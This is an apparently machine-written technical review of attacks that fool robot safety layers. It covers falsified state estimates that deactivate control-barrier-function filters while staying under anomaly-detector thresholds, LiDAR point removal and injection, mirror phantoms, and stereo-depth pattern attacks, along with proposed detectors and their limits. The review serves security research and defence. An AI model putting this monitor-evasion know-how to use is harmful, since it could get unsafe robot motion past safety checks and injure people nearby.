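# Attacks that fool a robot's safety monitor rather than its policy

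## What a robot's safety layer does and which inputs it trusts

Many robots run two kinds of control software, a policy and a safety layer. The *policy* chooses the actions that carry out the task, and in recent robots it is often a learned model. The *safety layer* is everything separate from the policy that can block, change or stop those actions for safety. Engineers can use a policy they cannot fully predict near people because a simpler component checks its movements. But the check depends on measurements, so an attacker who falsifies the position of a person, the distance to an obstacle or the robot's own speed can make the safety layer approve a dangerous movement without changing the layer's logic.

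A typical arrangement is the test cell that Parma, Tonola and colleagues built for *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026). An industrial arm, a UR10e, hangs from the ceiling and repeats a pick-and-place task beside a person. Its policy is plain: follow a planned path. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor gives a second reading of where the person is. The standard industrial safety layer, which the researchers used as their baseline, turns the distance between arm and person into a speed limit. That distance has to cover the robot's travel while it reacts and brakes, the person's travel over the same time, and a fixed reserve. The limit $v_{\max}$ is the robot speed at which these terms exactly use up the space available:

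$$d_0 = v_{\max}\,T_r + \frac{v_{\max}^2}{2a_s} + v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v_{\max}}{a_s}\right) + C$$

where $d_0$ is the measured distance, $v_h$ the person's approach speed (set at 1.6 m/s), $T_r$ the reaction time (0.15 s), $a_s$ the braking deceleration (2.5 m/s²) and $C$ the reserve (0.25 m). With these values the arm may approach at about 1.41 m/s when the person is two metres away and at 0.56 m/s when the person is one metre away. At 49 centimetres it may not approach at all.

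Suppose the person stands one metre away but the tracker measures two. The formula is still correct, but the limit it gives is about two and a half times too high. Approving unsafe motion is a *missed hazard*. Blocking safe motion is a *needless stop*, which reduces how much work the robot gets done. In 15,000 seconds of simulated work, the baseline arm completed 41 laps of its task, while a controller that also used the person's acceleration and could bend its path slightly completed 789. Gains this large push designers to use more information about the scene, which adds inputs that can be wrong.

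### Kinds of safety layer

The simplest kind is a protective stop, in which the robot halts when a person enters a zone. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists light curtains, safety mats and scanners among the devices that detect the intrusion. In one variant, the motors keep their power while the controller holds the arm still, and any movement of the arm triggers an immediate stop. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The newer edition uses the term "monitored standstill" for this powered standstill. It also replaces "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the risk assessment and the whole installation, including any scanner that guards the arm.

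The distance-based limit in the UR10e cell belongs to a second kind, speed and separation monitoring. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* sets out the full sum behind it, the protective separation distance:

$$S = S_H + S_R + S_S + C + Z_R + Z_D$$

The first three terms cover the person's movement, the robot's movement while it reacts, and its stopping distance. $C$ is a margin for human reach. $Z_R$ and $Z_D$ allow for uncertainty about the positions of the robot and the person. The robot's own uncertainty is typically a tenth of a millimetre, small enough to ignore. The person's is larger because it includes faults such as the low resolution of the LiDAR, a laser range scanner. The standard method therefore allows for ordinary sensor error, but an attacker could cause errors larger than it allows for.

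A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. It monitors the policy's commands and modifies them only when necessary, according to *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a review by Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026). The usual design replaces an unsafe action with the nearest action it classifies as safe, but some designs switch controllers instead. Model predictive shielding, one of the methods in the review, checks whether the robot could follow the policy for one more control interval and then still reach safety by a prepared backup manoeuvre. If it could not, the backup takes over immediately. Kim and colleagues note that because this check tests the backup, the filter may intervene even when the policy's own plan would have stayed safe.

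A *monitor* watches signals and raises an alarm or triggers a stop, without altering the action itself. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that learned policies need monitors because they will inevitably meet conditions in which their behaviour becomes unreliable. Its monitor, Sentinel, measures how much the policy's planned actions change from one moment to the next. Other monitors look for unusual inputs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tests for both unusual inputs and inconsistent plans in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It uses both tests because such a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and some failures come from inconsistent plans in a scene that looks normal. Before the robot carries out a proposed action, the monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026)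 estimates the risk that the action would lead to failure.

### The control barrier function

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, or CBF. This works like a rule for driving towards a wall that keeps the car's speed proportional to the remaining distance, so the speed falls to zero at the wall.

To apply it, a designer chooses a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The value of $h$ is the safety margin. Parma and colleagues use the smallest distance between arm and person that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus the 0.25 m reserve. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. It concerns the boundary, where $h = 0$: a system that starts in the safe set stays there if $h$ is never decreasing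 at that boundary. The CBF condition extends the requirement to the whole safe set in a graded form. In its simplest version it reads

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes under action $u$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its own size. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, a margin of 50 centimetres may shrink at 50 centimetres per second, and a margin of 5 centimetres at 5. It follows that a margin starting at $h(0)$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, a curve that approaches zero without reaching it. A larger $\gamma$ lets the robot come close quickly and brake late.

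The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the safety layer chooses the one closest to the policy's proposed action. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the layer leaves it unchanged.

The method tolerates small errors. When noise pushes the robot slightly outside the safe set, $h$ turns negative, and the same inequality then requires $h$ to rise, which steers the robot back. The robot's physical limits can delay this correction. In a real-world test, Parma and colleagues recorded moments when $h$ was below zero but the arm was still moving towards a fast-approaching person, because it could not reverse at once.

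A more basic limitation is that the robot never has its true state $x$, only a *state estimate* of its positions and speeds, computed from sensor readings. If the estimate lies deep inside the safe set, the filter computes a large margin and a permissive limit, wherever the robot really is. The recovery effect does not help, because it begins only when the computed margin is negative. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) presents an attack that biases the estimate towards the interior of the safe set so that the filter accepts unsafe actions.

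The theorems about control barrier functions (CBFs) still hold when a safety monitor is fooled, but their premises are no longer met. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states such premises openly for AEGIS, a CBF filter added to vision-language-action (VLA) policies. The proof that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle assumes that the system has picked out the right hazard, cleaned the depth data precisely and enclosed the whole obstacle in its geometric model.

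### Dedicated and shared inputs

Safety engineers have traditionally relied on simple inputs. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mobile platform that must not hit a person. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects, which requires no learned model. This approach is not enough when the right response depends on what the obstacle is. A car's emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow for another vehicle, and a laser reading alone does not distinguish the two. Stopping for everything would make the car useless. Telling them apart takes a camera and a neural network, and the network can be wrong with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues also observe that traditional monitors often assume the state estimate is correct.

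Robot cells have also moved toward safety layers that rely on learned perception. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, deep-learning models locate the people in the workspace, and the safety layer uses those locations to set the permitted robot speed.

Whether a safety layer shares inputs with the policy is a separate question from whether it is learned. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes in camera images, an instruction and, in some systems, the robot's joint positions and speeds, and attackers can exploit all of these inputs (Li, Yin and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). The AEGIS safety layer uses some of the same inputs. Its vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, identifies the most critical obstacle from the instruction and the main camera view, and AEGIS then uses depth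 data to locate that obstacle in space.

Other layers use the policy's own internal computation. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, 2026) detects failures from a VLA model's internal activations and matches or beats monitors that use a separate vision-language model. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's *attention*, the weights that determine which parts of its input a transformer model draws on, to select which objects its filter treats as obstacles. Both designs save computation, but their checks depend on the input from the policy's cameras.

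| Input to the safety layer | Usual source | Relation to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a person in a zone | Light curtain, safety mat, safety scanner | Dedicated |
| Distance to a person | Laser scanner, radar or camera tracking | Dedicated in Parma and colleagues' cell |
| Contact force | Torque sensors in the joints | Usually dedicated |
| Joint positions and speeds | Encoders (sensors that measure joint motion) | Shared if the policy also takes them in |
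| Identity and position of obstacles | Camera, depth sensor, instruction | Partly shared in AEGIS |
| Activations, attention, planned actions | The policy's own computation | Produced by the policy |
| Predicted risk | Camera view and proposed action | Partly produced by the policy in ReAP |

A dedicated sensor, such as a scanner, can also give false readings, but an attacker who compromises the policy's camera does not automatically compromise the scanner.

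### What a false input can defeat

In the mildest case, the attack fools the policy but the safety layer can still stop the robot. The attacker usually uses an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern designed to cause errors in a vision model. *RECLAIM* (2026) explains how a patch in the camera view can redirect a VLA policy's actions without changing the policy's parameters. The robot may then ruin its task, but a working protective stop would still halt it when someone stepped into the zone.

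Park and colleagues' simulations suggest how much unsafe behaviour a safety layer can prevent, although they included no attacker. In one group of tasks with a stationary obstacle near the target, the unfiltered policy hit the obstacle in 95.0% of episodes. A basic control barrier function (CBF) filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start reduced this to 9.0%.

The safety layer can also be fooled, as happened by accident in the same experiments. The basic filter used the same mathematics as before, and the only problem was that it never updated the obstacle's position. When the obstacle moved during the episode, collisions occurred in 90.5% of episodes with the filter and 90.0% without it. The filter made almost as little difference in two of the other three task groups.

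The harm from a missed hazard depends on the policy. If the policy keeps the robot clear of people on its own, the fault may never show. The UR10e arm follows its path whether or not someone is in the way, so a false distance is enough to endanger that person even though the policy is working as designed.

The third possibility is that one input fools both the policy and the safety layer. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault or attack defeats two components meant to back each other up. This is possible when the same camera image feeds a VLA policy and its obstacle detector. But a pattern that misleads one need not mislead the other, because the policy turns the image into motion, while the vision-language model in AEGIS turns it into the name of an object. To demonstrate a common-cause failure, a test must send the same false input to both, and the robot must then make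 the unsafe movement.

### Terms for describing an attack

Nearly all the attacks discussed here happen after training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls altering a trained model's inputs *evasion* and distinguishes it from poisoning, which corrupts the model during training.

A *digital attack* alters data inside the system, for instance by changing pixels in a stored image or measurements on their way from a sensor to the state estimator. A *physical attack* alters the scene or the signal reaching the sensor. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of black lines on a road that a perception model misclassifies as lane markings. Success with one kind of attack does not guarantee success with the other, because an attacker who edits pixels controls exactly what the model receives, while the effect of a printed pattern also depends on the lighting, the viewing angle and the camera.

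Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for worst-case testing, and NIST's definition includes attackers who know which defences are in place. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only observe inputs and outputs. In a *gray-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

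*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of physical patches against VLA policies, covers the two main settings, white-box and black-box. The white-box attacker can compute how the policy's output responds to small changes in the image. The black-box attacker can submit images and instructions but sees only the predicted actions. Neither attacker can change the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. These settings describe only access to the policy. For an attack on a safety layer, the attacker's access to the filter, the monitor and the detector that feeds them also matters, and an attacker may know one of these components thoroughly and the others hardly at all.

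## How a false state estimate makes a correct safety filter approve unsafe motion

The guarantee behind a safety filter concerns the true state of the robot and its surroundings, but the filter computes its limits from an estimate. In many robots the estimate comes from an *observer*, a program that repeats two steps. It predicts the next state from the previous estimate and the latest motor command, and it then corrects the prediction with a new measurement:

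$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x_{\text{predicted}} + K\,(y - \hat y)$$

Here $y$ is the measurement, $\hat y$ is the measurement that the prediction implies, and the gain $K$ sets how strongly the observer corrects its prediction. The difference $y - \hat y$ is the *residual*. If the observer predicts that a person is 1.00 m away, the sensor reads 1.04 m and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 1.01 m. The best-known observer is the Kalman filter, which derives its gain from the expected noise. Unlike a safety filter, it only estimates the state and does not block commands.

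A filter based on a control barrier function (CBF) enforces its condition at the state estimate $\hat x$, not at the true state $x$. Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that most safety filters assume the two are equal.

### When an estimate deactivates a filter

Arnström and Teixeira define the resulting failure precisely. For any state $x$, let $U(x)$ be the set of actions that satisfy the filter's condition at that state. A state estimate $\hat x$ *deactivates* the filter when at least one action $u$ passes the test at the estimated state but would fail it at the true one:

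$$u \in U(\hat x) \quad\text{and}\quad u \notin U(x)$$

A deactivated filter is still running, and its arithmetic is still right. The term means only that some unsafe action would now get through.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and its filter allows up to 1 m/s of approach speed for each metre of margin beyond that distance. The person stands still 0.8 m away, so the true margin is 0.3 m and the robot may approach at up to 0.3 m/s. If the state estimate puts the person 1.2 m away, the filter computes a margin of 0.7 m and allows up to 0.7 m/s. It then accepts speeds above 0.3 m/s and up to 0.7 m/s that it should reject, such as a policy's request for 0.6 m/s.

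| Estimated distance (true distance 0.8 m) | Permitted speed | Effect on a command of 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | Slowed more than necessary |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | Slowed correctly |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m/s | Passed unchanged |

A distance estimate that is too short makes the robot get less work done, but the filter still works, because every action it permits is also safe at the true distance. Only errors that make the robot's situation look safer than it is are dangerous.

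If the error stays at 0.4 m and the policy keeps asking for 0.6 m/s, the robot crosses the 0.5 m limit in just under 0.6 seconds. It then slows smoothly, as the filter's rule requires, and stops about 10 cm from the person. The filter detects no violation because the estimated distance never falls below 0.5 m.

The same 0.4 m error matters less when the person is three metres away. The filter should allow 2.5 m/s but allows 2.9 m/s, which affects only a very fast robot. Under the definition, the filter is deactivated in both cases, so the definition alone does not measure how dangerous an error is.

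### The same failure without an attacker

Rober and colleagues produced this failure on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which had to walk past two obstacles to a goal. The robot tracked its position using only its own motion sensors, and it consistently underestimated how far it had walked, by up to 18%. The researchers also added a sideways error of 15 cm. In three of ten trials with a standard CBF filter, the robot's centre crossed a keep-out boundary around an obstacle, which counted as a collision.

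The two errors caused different collisions. In one trial, the sideways error put the estimated position on the far side of the first obstacle, so the filter steered too little. In the other two, the robot had walked farther than estimated, and it hit the second obstacle.

Rober and colleagues also simulated 1,000 drone flights at each of several error levels. When they raised the largest possible error from 0.1 to 0.3 on their scale, the share of flights in which the standard filter allowed a safety violation rose from 0.1% to 17.7%. They drew these errors at random, so some pointed in a harmless direction, whereas an attacker would choose the direction.

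Accurate state estimates are necessary for safety but not sufficient. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made all seven filters they tested fail, in simulation and on a real humanoid, even though the filters received accurate states.

### Attacks on the estimate in simulation

Arnström and Teixeira's 2024 paper describes a digital attack that replaces the true measurements with false ones on the link between the sensors and the observer. Such a link is most exposed when it runs over a network. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, give the example of mobile robots that rely on remote controllers or estimators.

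The attacker in the 2024 study has extensive access:

- It can change every measurement freely.
- It knows the observer's gain, how measurements depend on the state, and the threshold of the alarm that watches for bad data.
- It knows the current estimate and can compute the filter's safety margin there.

This is close to white-box access to the safety layer, except that an attacker who can read the state estimate directly does not need a model of how the robot moves. Otherwise, the attacker would have to run a copy of the observer, which requires that model and the robot's starting state.

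The test system was a *double integrator*, an object on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. The object must not pass a wall, and its acceleration cannot exceed 1 unit in either direction. At speed $v$ towards the wall it needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop. It is therefore safe as long as its distance $s$ from the wall is at least that large, which gives the margin

$$h = 2s - v^2$$

An error in the estimated distance or speed can inflate this margin. At a distance of 0.5 and a speed of 1, the true margin is zero and the object must brake fully. If the estimated speed is 0.8, the filter computes a margin of 0.36 and permits weaker braking than the object needs.

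The object began at rest, 1.75 units from the wall, while the controller constantly commanded full acceleration towards the wall. Without an attack, the filter kept the object in the safe set. Under attack, during a three-second simulation, the estimated path stayed in the safe set while the true path left it and passed the wall. The object left the safe set sooner when the system measured both position and speed than when it measured position alone. Arnström and Teixeira had expected this, because the second measurement gave the attacker more to falsify.

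These attacks don't always require detailed prior knowledge of a robot's software. In *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira (2025) describe an attacker who starts without knowing the robot's dynamics, the safe set or the observer's gain. The attacker can change the measurements, but otherwise only watches what enters and leaves the observer: the measurements, the motor commands and the predicted measurements. A 100-second recording was enough to build a substitute for the missing knowledge.

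The attacker has to imitate the observer, not the physical robot. Engineers usually build observers on simplified models, often linear ones, which are easier to recover from data. The 2025 method also extends to safety filters that do not use control barrier functions.

Another test used an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod that a motor balances upright. The pendulum had to stay within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) of vertical, and a CBF filter enforced a combined limit on its angle and speed. The attack began one second into the run, and the pendulum then left the safe set while its estimated state remained inside it.

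Keeping the filter's design secret therefore gives little protection once an attacker can read and rewrite the observer's data. Getting that access is still hard, and neither study tested how an attacker might get it on a working robot. Both attacks ran only in simulation, on systems with two state variables, and neither involved a learned policy or a physical attack on a sensor.

### Where the unsafe command comes from

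A deactivated filter does no harm until the policy commands something unsafe. In the distance example, a policy that approaches at 0.2 m/s is safe with either estimate. In their 2024 paper, Arnström and Teixeira call deactivation "a necessary first step in a two-pronged attack", in which the second step would alter the policy's command. They did not study that second step. In their simulation, the unsafe command came from the controller, which constantly pushed towards the wall.

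In the pendulum experiment, by contrast, the controller was an ordinary rule for keeping the rod upright. Such a controller also works from an estimate of the state. A torque that suits the estimated angle and speed can be wrong for the true ones, so false measurements may have both spoiled the command and stopped the filter from correcting it. That would be a common-cause failure, although the experiment does not separate the two effects.

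An attacker may not need to tamper with a learned policy's commands, because the policy can behave unsafely on its own, as one did without a safety filter in Park and colleagues' simulations.

### Why an alarm on the size of errors can miss the attack

Many control systems include an *anomaly detector* that raises an alarm when a measurement differs too much from its predicted value. In its simplest form it compares the size of the residual with a threshold $\delta$:

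$$\|y - \hat y\| > \delta$$

The threshold has to be high enough that ordinary sensor noise doesn't constantly set off the alarm. Any false measurement that keeps the residual below the threshold therefore passes, and both of Arnström and Teixeira's attacks do this. In the pendulum test, the residuals under attack were no larger than the measurement noise.

Small errors can do serious damage because they add up. Suppose each correction moves the estimate by one millimetre. A thousand corrections in random directions typically leave the estimate about three centimetres from where it began, while a thousand in the same direction move it a metre. An alarm that checks only the size of each correction gives the same result in both cases.

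Accurate measurements normally correct an estimate that drifts from the truth, but false measurements remove that correction. The residual compares each measurement with a prediction computed from the observer's previous estimate. If an attacker moves the measurements and the estimate away from the truth together, the residual stays small however large the true error becomes. Similarly, a clock that is five minutes fast still advances by one minute every minute, so predicting each reading from the last would not reveal the fault.

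In *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, Gualandi and Papadopoulos simulated attacks on a three-metre robot arm with six joints, whose task was to hold its hand still. The attacker knew everything about the system but could change only the sensor readings. The anomaly detector added up the squared residuals over a sliding window, which made it stronger than a check on single measurements, and they tuned it to give about one false alarm per million samples. The hand moved up to 3.68 m from its assigned position without triggering the alarm, compared with up to 3.58 m when there was no detector.

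That experiment had no safety filter, so it is evidence about the alarm only. Gualandi and Papadopoulos attribute the alarm's weakness to what they call an integrator vulnerability. Their controller cancels the arm's inertia and gravity in software, which leaves each joint behaving like a double integrator. In such systems, once a constant sensor error has settled into the estimate, the residuals have the same statistical distribution as in normal operation, so the error is detectable only during the brief transition after it begins. The simulated attack varied the error over time, but Gualandi and Papadopoulos argue that it still exploited this weakness.

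### Checking the direction of the errors

An attack of this kind consistently pushes the state estimate towards safety, whereas noise should push it towards danger about as often as towards safety. Arnström and Teixeira (2024) propose running a second detector alongside the usual alarm to look for this pattern.

For each residual, the detector calculates how much the resulting correction raises the computed safety margin. It divides that by the largest rise that any residual below the alarm threshold could cause. The score $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the correction pushes the estimate towards the safe side as strongly as it can without setting off the ordinary alarm, and a negative score means that it pushes towards danger. Single scores say little, because noise sometimes points towards safety by chance. The detector therefore averages them over a window of length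 $T$ and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold $\nu$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{t-T}^{t} \rho(\tau)\,d\tau > \nu$$

In the double-integrator simulation, the window was 0.25 seconds long and the threshold was 0.9. The attack held the score at 1 throughout, and the detector flagged it after about 0.2 seconds. Most of that delay is the time the window takes to fill. Arnström and Teixeira also tried false measurements that pointed in random directions but were equally hard for the ordinary alarm to detect. As intended, the new detector did not flag these, because they did not consistently push the estimate towards safety.

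During a 0.2-second delay, a robot approaching at 0.7 m/s, the speed wrongly permitted in the distance example, travels 14 cm before it begins to brake. A shorter window would reduce the delay, but chance runs of noise would then trigger more false alarms.

The evidence for the detector is also narrow. Arnström and Teixeira tested it on one simulated system, against the attack they had designed it to catch. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted. In the 2025 pendulum test, the residuals were clearly biased after the attack began. They suggest that a detector of this type could use that bias, but they did not run one.

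No residual test, whether of size or direction, can find an error that the sensors never contradict. The Go2's drift was probably such an error, because no sensor on the robot measured its position in the room. Designers can also build an error margin into the filter, but Stafström and colleagues found in simulation that a margin sized for ordinary noise did not stop the 2024 attack. Or they can reconstruct the state securely from several sensors. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a flight-control filter.

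## Attacks on distance, depth and touch sensors

Arnström and Teixeira's simulated attacker rewrote measurements between the sensor and the observer. A physical attack doesn't need access to that link, because it changes the light or magnetic field that reaches the sensor. The sensor then reports a false distance or force as an ordinary reading. Most published experiments of this kind concern cars or research robots, and many measured only the false reading, with no safety layer to act on it.

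### How LiDAR errors reach the safety layer

A LiDAR sensor emits laser pulses and times their reflections. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of 19 physical attacks on vehicle LiDAR, describe the most common design. It computes the distance $d$ from the round-trip time $\Delta t$ and the speed of light $c$:

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

Light takes about 13 nanoseconds to travel to a person two metres away and back, and an error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to build a *point cloud*, a set of positions where light bounced off something.

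A protective stop can use these points directly by checking whether any lie inside the guarded zone. Speed and separation monitoring needs a distance, which it can take from the nearest point on a person. In both cases, a false point close to the robot tends to cause a needless stop, and a missing point tends to make the monitor miss a hazard.

Suppose the speed limit in Parma and colleagues' cell depended on the nearest LiDAR point. A person stands one metre from the arm, and the wall behind them is four metres from it. The correct limit is 0.56 m/s. If the points on the person disappear, the wall becomes the nearest surface and the formula permits about 2.7 m/s. A false point half a metre from the arm would slow it almost to a halt.

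### Removing points from a scan

An attacker can add or remove points in a LiDAR sensor's data by shining laser light at the sensor. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues reported the widest published effects in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), where they tested newer sensors after earlier studies had relied on a single older model. According to a summary of their results in *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025), the removal attack eliminated almost all points across 80 degrees of the horizontal view, and the injection attack falsified 99% of the points across 83 degrees.

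A person half a metre wide, standing two metres away, takes up about 14 degrees of the view, so an 80-degree gap could hide several people side by side. The attack creates the gap by turning the points there into scattered noise, which the robot's own clean-up software easily filters out.

Many newer LiDAR sensors vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that they can reject light from other sources. Later work by Nagata's group describes this as an effective defence against injected points. However, the removal attack also worked on state-of-the-art sensors, so the protection appears to be weaker against removed points, which are the more dangerous error.

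Laser attacks are also limited in practice because the attacker needs a direct line of sight to the sensor and has to keep aiming at it while the robot moves. *PhantomLiDAR* instead investigates electromagnetic interference with the sensor's internal circuits.

The 80-degree figure measures points lost from a scan. Whether a robot would hit someone depends on how its safety layer treats a direction from which no light returns. The layer would miss the person if it treats that direction as empty space, but would stop the robot if it treats the missing light as a sensor fault. Treating it as a fault would also cause needless stops, because beams that point at open space return nothing either.

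None of the LiDAR experiments described here used a certified safety scanner, the device that guards many industrial robot cells. Such a scanner can differ from a car's LiDAR in optics, signal processing and response to faults, so the results on car sensors leave open whether it would fail in the same way.

### Mirrors

A mirror can produce both errors without emitting any light. If it deflects a beam away from an object, the LiDAR receives no reflection from that object. If the deflected beam hits something else and returns by way of the mirror, the sensor assumes that the light travelled in a straight line. It then places a phantom object behind the mirror, at a distance of

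$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

where $d_{LM}$ is how far the mirror stands from the sensor, and $d_{MS}$ is how far the second object stands from the mirror. With a mirror three metres away and a wall four metres from the mirror, a false surface appears seven metres away in the direction of the mirror. Protection against foreign light does not help, because the light is the sensor's own.

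*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla et al., 2025) tested object removal and addition attacks outdoors on a car with a LiDAR on its roof. The attacker had no access to the car's software and only placed mirrors in the surroundings beforehand. A mirror obscured a traffic cone from the sensor in the removal test, and mirrors created phantom obstacles in the addition test.

The car ran Autoware, a complete driving system, so the experiment tested the attack's effects on driving as well as on the point cloud. Phantom obstacles corrupted the car's map of occupied space, led to false detections and triggered emergency braking, which is a safety response. The main unsafe behaviour that Yahia and colleagues report is a needless stop. Their removal attack is evidence that a mirror can hide an object from LiDAR, but it doesn't show that the car would hit the object.

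### When false points move the robot's estimated position

False points can also lead to a missed hazard if the robot uses the scan to work out where it is. Many robots do this by *scan matching*, in which software compares each new scan with earlier ones, or with a map, and finds the movement that best lines them up. If enough false points shift between scans, the software computes a movement that the robot never made.

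A safety layer that keeps the robot out of zones drawn on a map needs the robot's position in the room, unlike one that measures the distance to the nearest object. A wrong position has the same effect on the map-based layer as the drift that made Rober and colleagues' walking robot cross a keep-out boundary.

The 2025 *SLAMSpoof* experiments produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three localisation programs on a moving ground vehicle. The attacker knew the vehicle's route and LiDAR model, but not which program it ran. Nagata and colleagues assumed that the vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone. The attack worked best in open areas, where the software has few features to rely on and those features lie close together.

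Buildings and indoor rooms offer many more features, which should make scan matching harder to fool. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested an attack designed for such places. They simulated 100 attacker positions along each of three recorded routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached three metres. The new attack succeeded in 87.2% of cases on average, compared with 22.8% for an older injection method, although both could falsify 80 degrees of the view.

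In an indoor experiment with real sensors, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three programs tested. Two of them also used an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, so combining LiDAR with a second sensor did not by itself prevent the errors. The success rates come from running each program 100 times on recorded data, not from 100 separate passes by a robot. The experiment used an older LiDAR model without protection against light from other sources, and Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against newer models.

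Mirrors avoid that obstacle. For *MirrorDrift* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues mounted a LiDAR that recognises its own pulses on an electric wheelchair and took it along an outdoor course past a moving mirror. The position errors ranged from 3.46 to 6.03 metres. They also ran simulations with a different LiDAR that separated the two effects of a mirror, hiding real points and adding false ones:

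| Localisation program | No mirror (simulated) | Hidden points only (simulated) | False points only (simulated) | Outdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 m | 0.19 m | 3.26 m | 6.03 m |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 m | 0.24 m | 2.24 m | 3.46 m |
| GLIM | 0.21 m | 0.13 m | 2.29 m | 4.77 m |

Hiding points barely affected the position estimate, because the remaining points were enough to align the scans. The false points caused almost all of the error, so they are more dangerous for localisation, even though they would only stop a robot with a guarded zone.

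The attacker has to know the route and put the mirror close to it. In simulation, a mirror more than about three metres from the robot's path produced fewer false points, and careful placement was little better than random placement. All three localisation studies report errors in the estimated position, but none tested a safety layer that used the estimate, so it is still an inference that these errors would lead to unsafe movement.

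### Stereo cameras and repeated patterns

A stereo camera has two lenses a short distance apart. A nearby object appears at different places in the two images, just as a finger held in front of the face seems to jump sideways when one eye closes and the other opens. Software finds the same spot in both images and measures how far it has shifted. The depth $Z$ is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $s$ the shift, also in pixels. A large shift means that the object is near. A safety layer can use the depth as its distance to a person, or to place an obstacle in space, as AEGIS does with its depth data.

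The calculation depends on matching the right spots, and a repeated pattern makes that difficult. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a striped surface two metres away shifts by 60 pixels between the two images. If the stripes are 20 pixels apart in the image, the software may match a neighbouring stripe instead and calculate a shift of 40 or 80 pixels. The surface then seems to be 3 metres or 1.5 metres away. In the speed formula from Parma and colleagues' cell, these errors would change the limit from the correct 1.41 m/s to about 2.1 or 1.0 m/s, so the same stripes can cause a missed hazard or a needless stop.

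The University of Florida's September 2026 announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, describes this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi led the research, with partners at two Japanese universities. In a driving scenario, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of it closer than it was. According to the university, the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

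The announcement doesn't report the size of the error in metres or how often a vehicle braked, so it is better evidence of a perception error than of a failed safety function. The driving example is also a needless stop, although Rampazzi points out that unexpected hard braking can endanger the vehicles behind. The team says an attacker could also make obstacles seem farther away. The problem can occur without an attacker, since an ordinary fence can have the same kind of pattern.

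Repeating a pattern is not always enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a small patch with a simply repeated pattern and found almost no effect. The software estimated the patch's distance at 7.1 metres instead of the true 7 metres. Specially optimised patches misled two depth-estimation networks and, in real-world conditions, commercial Intel RealSense depth cameras. The University of Florida team also found that a small pattern can be enough, but only if the attacker places it strategically.

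*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) measured depth errors from a moving ground vehicle. The vehicle drove towards printed patches and stopped two metres away, collecting about 144 pairs of images per test. It had no LiDAR to measure the true distance, so the researchers had to estimate that from the images too. They did not connect the camera to a safety function.

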